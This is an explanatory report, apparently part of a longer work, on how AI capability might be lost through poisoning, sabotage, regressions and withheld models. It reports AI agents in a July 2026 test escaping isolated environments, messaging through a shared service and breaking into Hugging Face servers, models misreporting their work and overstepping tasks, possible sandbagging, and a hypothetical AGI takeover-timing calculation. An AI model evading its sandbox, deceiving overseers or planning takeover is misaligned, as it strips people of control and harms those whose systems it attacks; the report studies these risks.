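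A poisoner would probably need far more than 250 documents to make a model worse at most tasks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of damage by mixing gibberish or text in another language into training data and measuring how well the models predict clean text. It finds that the damage depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

The square rule from the work on strong model collapse gives a rough idea of how little 250 documents would affect general ability. For the largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and the square of that share is less than three trillionths. The rule doesn't describe backdoors, but it suggests why so few documents can plant a trigger without noticeably affecting average performance. If an attacker planted enough poison to lower general ability,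 the damage would be easy to detect, and the developer could decline to release the model.

A backdoor could still cause a widespread but temporary failure. Anthropic mentions that attackers could put trigger phrases on websites to make models that read those pages unusable. If many companies' models had the same backdoor, someone could set it off in all of them at once. Once engineers identified the trigger phrase, they could remove it from incoming text, so the failure would probably be short.

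It would take much less poison to make people stop trusting a model. Suppose a hospital learns that its AI gives wrong drug doses in response to some unknown phrase. The AI may be wrong in only one of every 10,000 cases, but the hospital can't tell in advance which one. The hospital might reasonably stop using the AI for prescriptions, and patients would lose the benefit of a system that had kept nearly all its ability.

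## Attack and sabotage between rival AI projects

A company or government that falls behind in AI can try to hold back whoever is ahead. It can poison the leader's training data, break into the leader's computers, bomb its data centers or cut off its supply of chips.

Attacking a rival's systems can destroy model weights or the machines that run them. Cutting off a rival's inputs, such as chips or access to another company's model, leaves its existing models intact but makes them harder to run or their successors harder to build. Opponents can also adapt, so that an unchanged model does worse against them. For example, a model that protects a bank's computers becomes less useful when criminals find methods it doesn't recognize.

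### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of sabotage between AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They named the theory after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack.

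The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. A state that built superintelligence and lost control of it could endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. The argument also requires that rivals can detect the project early and damage it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think they can, because frontier AI depends on large data centers and AI companies are fairly easy to spy on. If all this is true, a state gains little by racing ahead and may prefer to hold back or accept inspections.

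Sabotage would begin with small, secret attacks and become more open and destructive if the target didn't stop:

| Form of sabotage | What the project loses | What it needs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly corrupting a training run | Training since the last good copy | The saved copy and more time |
| Cyberattack that destroys chips | Computing power | New chips |
| Military strike on a data center | Computing power and any weights stored only there | A new site, chips and electricity |
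| Attacks on targets other than AI | Nothing directly | An end to the wider conflict |

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon questions the claim about dominance. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block every missile sent in return. A nuclear power could therefore still deter an invasion by a country with much better AI, and would have less reason to risk a war over a data center. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its nuclear weapons to become useless might attack anyway.

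### Could a state detect the project in time?

For MAIM to work, each side has to know which actions would provoke sabotage and be able to tell when the other side takes them. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop better AI on their own. He expects the process to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

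*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this red line comes too late. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, so it favors earlier limits. The paper warns that automated research might move too fast for a rival to respond. A developer could also approach the line gradually, with AI taking over slightly more of the research each month, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Even the developer often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from much less information.

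AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centers, which are fairly easy to count, may be poor measures of progress. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials, partly because it had cost much less to develop than leading American models. Satellite images would not reveal a better training method, which can fit in a short document. Progress could also be spread across many laboratories and sites, and rivals would have to monitor each one.

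If a state misses a rival's project that has crossed the red line, the rival may become dominant, and if it mistakes a harmless project for a threat, it may start a war. Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a state watches 100 foreign projects, of which one has crossed the red line, and its analysts recognize such a project 90% of the time but wrongly suspect 5% of the others. On average they will raise five or six false alarms for each correct one, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

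Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they don't have to rely on spying alone. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it can't detect them until the inspections begin. If projects become smaller or more scattered, the proposal relies on future AI tools to help with verification. AI Frontiers objects that these tools don't exist and might arrive too late.

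Spying could increase tension, since agents who report on a rival's progress can also steal its secrets. But theft threatens the survival of AI capability less than destruction does, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and creates another copy.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM by arguing that powerful states would probably threaten each other's AI projects with or without a formal arrangement, and that suitable measures could make these threats more stable. This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare MAIM with a world in which nobody considers sabotage. It doesn't solve the problem of detection, though, because states that want to avoid war still need to know what their rivals are building.

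### Lost capability or lost time

Hendrycks and his co-authors say sabotage would delay a rival's AI project, and MIRI thinks it may be hard to delay one for long. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training. If somebody corrupts the run, the developers will probably notice before it ends and can return to the last good copy of the model.

Damage to hardware takes longer to repair, but it is hard to destroy enough hardware. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program and probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, and their operators could switch off the power when they noticed an attack. In two series of war games that MIRI describes, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed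 progress on both sides but didn't stop it. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and a game can't show how real engineers would cope with an attack.

The effect on progress depends on how often attacks succeed and how much work each one destroys. If a successful attack happens every T days and costs c days of work, the project advances at

1 − c/T

of its normal speed. With an attack every 30 days that costs 10 days, the project still advances at two thirds of its normal speed. Progress stops if every attack costs as much work as the developers have done since the previous one. Even then, the older models remain, so the best available capability levels off but does not fall.

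If MAIM works as intended, AI capability would therefore plateau. Both sides would stay below the red line and keep using the AI they already had. That might include AGI, since the line is meant to prevent superintelligence.

A lasting decline is more likely if deterrence fails and the conflict grows. MIRI argues that the threat of delay would not stop a state that believed its survival depended on superintelligence. An effective threat might have to include attacks on other industries or on the state itself. Mueller discusses a further danger, that the victim of a secret attack may not know whom to blame. A major war could destroy many data centers, along with the power stations and factories that survivors would need to replace them.

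Deterrence also conflicts with protecting AI capability. Mueller lists hardening facilities, hiding them and making them easier to repair as ways to discourage an attack. If both sides did this well, neither could credibly threaten to stop the other. MAIM works best when data centers remain easy to damage. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building them in remote areas so that a strike would not kill civilians, but this would also make the decision to attack easier.

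### Would AGIs fight one another?

AGIs might also attack each other on their own initiative. If each AGI has a single fixed goal that it will pursue regardless of the consequences, and different AGIs have incompatible goals, then each one is a threat to all the others as well as to people. An AGI planning to take over would gain strength by waiting, but developers would meanwhile be building more competitors. Even an updated version of the same AGI could be a competitor if its developers had changed its goal.

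A simple formula shows why this could lead to early attacks. Let P be the chance that an AGI could overpower humanity, and N the number of equally strong AGIs that would then fight for control. The chance of winning both contests is

P/N.

If P starts at 1% and doubles every year while N grows by 50% a year from 1, the AGI should wait between six and seven years, until P reaches 100% and its overall chance of winning is about 7%. If instead P grows by 50% a year and N doubles, the overall chance is highest at the start, at 1%, so the AGI would attack at once and almost certainly fail. A slow takeover might therefore begin with a series of failed attacks, which would warn people of the danger.

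The stronger AGIs might also sabotage new ones to keep N small. If one AGI came close to winning, the others might help people stop it. In both cases, AIs would have a reason to damage other AIs, which could reduce the capability available to people.

The main reply is that the AGIs could bargain. Suppose a war between two of them would destroy a fifth of everything they both want, and one has a 70% chance of winning the rest. If they fight, they can expect 56% and 24% of the original total. If they divide it 70 to 30 without a war, both do better. They could also build a joint successor that pursues a mixture of their goals. Writing about human wars, Fearon argued that when rational opponents do fight, it is usually because they hide their true strength or can't trust each other to keep a promise.

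AGIs might have less trouble with both problems if they could inspect each other's programs. But developers can't currently read a neural network's goals from its weights, and an AGI might show its rival a false copy. An agreement could also break down if one side became stronger and no longer needed it.

Suppose two AGIs each have a 50% chance of success if both wait and a 20% chance if both attack. If only one attacks, its chance is 51% and the other's is 10%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both waited. Attacking a rival that waits adds only one percentage point, so a fairly small penalty for breaking an agreement not to attack could make waiting the better choice, as long as the other side also waited. An AGI that expected an attack would still have good reason to attack, since doing so would raise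 its chance from 10% to 20%.

The least certain assumption is that AGIs would have fixed goals that they pursued without limit. An AGI whose goal was to finish an accounting task and stop would have little reason to fight over the planet. If a war did occur, the winner would presumably keep its general capability, although people might no longer be able to use it. AGI would disappear entirely only if the fighting destroyed every copy or the equipment that runs them, or if people shut them all down.

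### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website distributes AI models and datasets, during a test. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The attack was not a contest between rival AIs, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and Hugging Face had no competing AI in the test.

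OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It had disabled some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had placed the agents in environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents working on these tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service, then used security flaws to reach the internet.

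Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents could already produce the required answers by cheating. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, so they searched Hugging Face's systems for information about it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the search could not have improved their scores.

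According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data. These statements rest mainly on the companies' own inquiries, because the outside investigators did not assess the extent of the security damage. However, OpenAI had advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its main findings.

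Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If attackers had deleted the public models, many copies would have survived on the computers of people who had already downloaded them. Secretly altering the models would have been more dangerous, because later users might have downloaded damaged versions without knowing it.

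The longest interruption to AI development was at OpenAI itself. OpenAI deactivated the research model that had driven most of the attack, encrypted its weights and restricted access to them (OpenAI, 2026). It had never planned to release this model. It also paused reinforcement learning on models it did plan to release, and postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved security. That run started again on August 28, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. The attack therefore delayed OpenAI's work and led it to withdraw one internal model, but the most capable public models continued to improve.

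The incident provides little evidence about whether AGIs with conflicting goals would fight. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly all the rest to copies of one research model. An agent lost nothing when another passed its test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, while others refused to take part. Agents did sometimes interfere with each other's work. OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, and treats this as a sign that some ethical limits still held.

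The evidence about deliberate sabotage is stronger. In a test, agents found previously unknown security flaws and coordinated an attack without human instructions. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar ability soon. A government or company that wanted to damage a rival could direct such agents at its weights, backups and power supplies. The test conditions made the attack more likely, though. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

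### Denying a rival access to models

A developer can also hold back competitors by refusing them access to its models. One reason to do so is to prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate another model's answers. Distillation can be a cheap way to catch up, and leading companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models.

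If companies managed to prevent this copying, their competitors would have to do more of the work themselves. The competitors' next models might improve less, but their current models would not get worse. Preventing copying also makes skills easier to lose. If a second company's model has some of the same skills as the first company's, those skills are less likely to disappear in an attack on the first company.

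Cutting off a company that builds products on someone else's model can have a more immediate effect. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intends to end its models' availability in Cursor, an AI programming tool, after SpaceX bought the company that makes it. OpenAI proposed November 12 as the date. Cursor's customers could then no longer use OpenAI's models in its software, which would reduce the capability available to those who prefer them. The models would not change, and OpenAI's other customers could still use them. Cursor also trains its own coding models, so its customers would still have AI.

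Such a decision would matter more if one company had the only AGI. A hospital or power company that depended on it might have no comparable replacement. If there were several suppliers, the customer could switch, although it would need time to test the new system and adapt its own software.

### Many developers, few chip factories

Several companies have models near the frontier, so destroying one company's weights would not remove most of what AI can do. Open models add protection because anyone can keep a copy. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best models overall. If that gap were the same when AGI arrived, destroying every closed AGI model would leave the world without AGI only if the attack came within roughly the first four months. After that, an open AGI would exist, and the attack would set the frontier back by about four months.

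This estimate may be too reassuring. Open models can match closed ones on a test and still be less useful in practice. Some of their progress may come from distilling closed models, so the gap could widen if the developers of closed models prevented this. Developers of open models might also stop releasing weights before their models reached AGI, for commercial reasons or because they considered a release too dangerous.

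Having more developers reduces the risk of losing AGI most when their individual risks are independent. Suppose five companies have AGI and each has a 10% chance of losing it in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five lose it that year is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if there is also a 1% chance of an event that stops all five at once, the chance that all five lose it is at least 1%, about a thousand times higher.

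A disruption to chip production could cause such an event. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and competing developers in many countries depend on them. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider this a serious weakness because a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off the supply. They want the United States and its allies to develop production elsewhere. The United States already uses export controls to slow AI development in China, which depends on foreign chips.

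Existing chips would keep working if production halted. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years (0.9⁵). Building a new chip factory takes about that long, although it also requires experienced engineers and specialized machines that only a few companies make. Meanwhile, companies might have to choose between serving users and training new models. The old models would work as before, but people would wait longer or pay more to use them.

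Destroying data centers would have a similar effect. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that work closely together, and these are difficult to hide. A finished model can usually run on far fewer. If an attack destroyed 90% of a company's chips, the rest might still run the same AGI for a tenth of its former users. A three-month training run would take two and a half years on the remaining chips. Destruction on this scale would greatly reduce available capability and delay successors, but an AGI would disappear completely only if too few machines were left anywhere to run a single copy.

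MIRI wants states to focus on these physical inputs. It proposes red lines against producing advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centers, because inspectors could check for these activities more easily than they could check a model's abilities. Such limits could prevent AGI. If states imposed them after AGI existed, they would have to decide whether to leave enough chips to run it.

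### When opponents adapt

A model can also lose ground without suffering damage or a shortage of chips. Chess provides a simple example because players' strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating. A player whose opponent is rated d points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Suppose two chess programs are equally strong, and one stays fixed while the other improves by 50 points a year. The fixed program's expected score falls from 50% to 19% after five years and 5% after ten. It plays exactly as well as before, and it would still beat the same people.

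An AGI that defended computer networks, traded shares or detected fraud could become less effective as its opponents adapted. They could study it, test attacks on a copy and keep those that worked. Restoring the AGI's original weights would not help, because they would not have changed. Adaptation by others would matter much less for tasks without an opponent, such as designing bridges or translating old letters.

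The attack on Hugging Face shows that defenders can adapt too. The company detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI reported a flaw in the shared software service to the service's developer and strengthened the isolation of its own test environments. Each improvement makes the same kind of attack harder to repeat, so repeated attacks may leave defenders' systems better protected than before.

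Competition can therefore make an old model less valuable while improving AI overall. AlphaZero, for example, had to keep improving because it played against copies of itself that improved as it did. AI companies have a similar reason to replace a model that falls behind. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that competition also encourages companies to neglect safety and security. A developer that releases new models quickly may stay ahead of its competitors but leave its weights and data centers easier to attack.

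## Reports that released models have become worse

Since at least 2023, users have complained that AI models were getting worse, and some of them were right. But in the best-documented cases, the developer had changed how the model behaved or had made a mistake in the software around it, and engineers could undo the damage.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known evidence of decline comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions to programmers, so the researchers could put the same questions to each.

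The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* tested whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March 2023 and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought the result to a wide audience.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "not prime", in both cases without checking any number. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, GPT-4's March version called nearly all of them prime, and its June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the guess had changed.

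Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew on all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those are even or end in 5, so a model could get most of them right by looking at the last digit.

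The two teams also interpret the March version's reasoning differently. The model listed every possible divisor of 19,997, then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou count this as correct reasoning, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor say the model only pretended to check the divisors.

In March, telling the model to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June the same instruction made almost no difference, because the model usually answered yes or no without writing out any steps. The average length of its answers fell from 638 characters to 4.

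GPT-4's results on the other tasks were mixed:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (an arithmetic puzzle) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering questions that take several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
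| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions it was willing to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions it was willing to answer | 21% | 5% |

The June version put formatting marks around its code for display in a chat window, and the website that tested the code rejected them. Without the marks, its code was correct more often than the March version's. The gain on Wikipedia questions is about as misleading as the loss on code, because the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a format that the search software couldn't read. In a separate test of following instructions, GPT-4's score on one type of request fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because it had started to capitalize the first letter of its answer.

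Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do (its capability) from what it does in response to a particular prompt (its behavior). Capability comes mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Developers fine-tune their models regularly, which can bring out or suppress a capability. By this account, GPT-4's behavior changed a great deal between March and June, but the study contains no evidence that the model lost any capability.

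That doesn't prove nothing was lost. Research on catastrophic forgetting has found that fine-tuning can also overwrite skills, and testing a few fixed prompts can't show whether a skill is gone or just needs a different request. To show a real loss, researchers would have to fail to recover the skill after trying many prompts and perhaps some brief retraining. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction is little comfort to users. A company whose software depended on GPT-4 returning bare code had a broken product in June, however good the code was. This was a decline in available capability, and the company could fix it by changing its prompt or deleting the extra marks.

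### Faults in the software that runs Claude

In 2025 some of Anthropic's Claude models got worse even though nobody had changed their weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's computer systems between August and early September.

On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The software tended to send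 follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

On August 25, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's chips caused Claude to occasionally pick tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious mistakes in code.

Another change Anthropic made in late August affected the step in which the software chooses among the most probable next tokens. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others more precise 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could calculate different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes left out altogether. Engineers had worked around this problem in December 2024, but they removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens.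 The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic corrected the misdirected requests on its own service from September 4 and on the last outside cloud platform by September 18. It reversed the other two changes between September 2 and 12 and replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly slower calculation.

The company's tests had missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which something had gone wrong. Average scores were of little help. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right, but only 40% when a request goes to the wrong server, then misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average by 0.3 points. That is less than the 1.3 points or so by which chance alone typically moves the score on a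 test of 1,000 questions. Misrouting 16% of requests lowers the average by 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but the share was that high for only an hour.

This is a real decline in the stored model, because the same weights performed worse on the same tasks. It also shows that repeating each calculation on separate machines can fail to catch errors, since machines running the same faulty program can all make the same mistake.

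Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | March 4 to April 7 | Faster but weaker answers |
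| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive work |
| An instruction to keep messages short | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The changes did not affect the model's weights or the API, which lets other companies' programs use the model directly, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). A programmer using the API could get better results from the same model than a Claude Code customer could. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. However, it knowingly accepted slightly weaker answers in return for speed when it lowered the default setting, and most users kept that setting.

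Anthropic's tests again missed problems before release. Several weeks of testing found no harm from the instruction to write less, and Anthropic detected the drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations after users had complained. Two unrelated internal experiments made the deletion fault hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the error but the older Opus 4.6 did not, which suggests that better models could help developers catch such faults before customers do.

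All these details come from Anthropic, and outsiders have no way to check most of them.

### When users become harder to please

In both cases, users noticed the problem before the developer's tests detected it. But people can also come to dislike a model that hasn't changed.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and then choose the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study includes only models that their developers had fixed in one version, which left about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

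For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. In the 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Voters in 2024 were just as likely as before to prefer the stronger model of a pair, so the models' ranking stayed the same even though people's opinion of them fell.

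The team found that the same voters became harsher over time. Stricter people also seem to have joined the site, since those who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" among all votes, including those on new models, hardly changed, at 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because voters' expectations had risen about as fast as the models' quality.

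The main rival explanation is that people started asking harder questions, which would make an old model fail more often. The researchers couldn't rule this out completely, because the data contained labels for each prompt's difficulty but not the prompts themselves. They did find the same rise among easy English prompts. They also identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

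Complaints are therefore a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of decline. A sudden wave of complaints about one product, as in the Claude cases, is stronger evidence than a slow rise in dissatisfaction across many products.

### New models that are worse at something

A new model can be better than its predecessor overall and still do worse on particular tests, as DeepSeek's V4 did on one programming test. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 gave invented answers 33% of the time on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. The smaller o4-mini did so 48% of the time.

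The o3 model also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%, so its result is not simply a loss of knowledge. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it is right more often and wrong more often. That may be an improvement for users who can check the answers, but o1 may have been the better model for those who can't. When OpenAI released GPT-5 four months later, it reported that the model's reasoning mode made 65% fewer factual errors than o3. The test was different, but the result suggests that the regression was a side effect of one round of training and not the start of a trend.

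The newest example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. OpenAI also found that people could more easily trick the model into answering dangerous requests, and it responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. These are losses of honesty and robustness more than of skill, but a more skillful model may be less useful if people can't trust its reports.

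Scores on some of the biology tests also fell slightly, while scores on harder ones rose a little overall. Mowshowitz raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. The suspicion is reasonable because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, but he offers no direct evidence of sandbagging. If he is right, a more capable model could score lower, and telling capability from behavior would be much harder than it was with prime numbers.

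### Models that companies hold back

Some models are unavailable because their owners chose not to offer them. In 2026, customers lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days. That September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision to shelve the release as a trade-off. OpenAI intended the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, so customers may have missed a gain in capability.

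On November 17, seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company claims that the model beats Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens. OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems that autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

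Shelving GPT-6.1 delayed an improvement, but customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. The suspension of Fable 5 took away a model people had been using, but its weights still existed and the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Neither case shows how long a company would hold a model back if it could not make a safe successor. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported on its own work, and GPT-6.2 is still worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. OpenAI evidently considered the remaining problem acceptable, but a problem that no developer could reduce to an acceptable level might keep a model out of use for years.

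### Claims that collapse has already begun

Some journalists have warned that AI models are already deteriorating because they learn from machine-written text. An article in Futurism describes this deterioration, known as model collapse, as a growing threat to the whole industry. It relies mainly on an essay by the technology columnist Steven Vaughan-Nichols, who predicts that companies will keep investing in AI until the answers become too bad for anyone to ignore.

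The main research the article cites is a Bloomberg study that compared 11 language models with and without access to outside documents. The models gave more unsafe answers, such as harmful or illegal advice, when they had that access. This is a useful warning for companies that build search into their chatbots, but it provides little evidence about collapse. The researchers measured safety, not ability. They also compared two ways of using the same model rather than an older model with a newer one, so training on machine-written text can't have caused the difference.

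The rising share of machine-written pages gives some reason to expect problems with future training data. To show that these problems had begun, a critic would need to identify a newly trained model that did worse than its predecessor across many tasks and give evidence that synthetic text was the cause. Neither Futurism nor the other reports of decline described here do this.

### How a decline would show up

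Overall, the measured capability of the best models has risen. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026, or about 12 points a year. During that time, the web filled with machine-written text, new questions on Stack Overflow nearly stopped, and users complained repeatedly that models were getting worse.

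This is strong evidence that the best new models have been better overall than the best old ones. But the record, meaning the best score so far, can never fall, even if newer models are worse. Suppose five successive models score 60, 70, 68, 65 and 62. The record goes from 60 to 70 and stays there, so a reader who saw only the record would think AI had reached a plateau, although each of the last three models scored lower than the one before.

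Different tests would reveal different kinds of decline:

| Test | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Run the same weights on the same tasks every month | Faulty machines or software |
| Run the same weights on new tasks of similar difficulty | The world has moved on |
| Run each developer's successive models on the same unpublished tasks | Decline between generations |
| Compare the public product with the same model used directly | Decline in available capability |

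Tests need to be large to detect small declines. If each round used new tasks, a tester would need roughly 2,800 tasks per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 3 percentage points in a model that gets about 80% of tasks right. Detecting a drop of 1 point would take about nine times as many. Reusing the same tasks can reduce these numbers, because the choice of tasks then adds no random variation between rounds.

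But tasks that stay in use for years tend to leak into training data, which could hide a real decline. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed this contamination as one of three hard problems in testing language models. The other two, both of which affected the prime-number test, are that small changes to a prompt can change the result and that a test may not measure what it appears to measure.

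Averages can also hide losses that matter to particular users. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was between a right answer and a wrong one, about 8% of the answers went from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. Some answers change by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice, 3% to 7% of each version's answers differed. A tester has to measure this variation before calling a changed answer a decline.

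When people judge models, their votes on unchanged models can help show whether they have become harsher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used the votes on other models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, and subtracted this from each model's results. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. If a model's ratings still fell clearly after this correction, the cause would more likely be the model or the way its developer ran it than the judges.

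All these methods require access to old models. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions available for only a few months, so outsiders had little time to repeat tests on them. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but the most capable models are usually closed, and only their developers can be sure of having the old versions.
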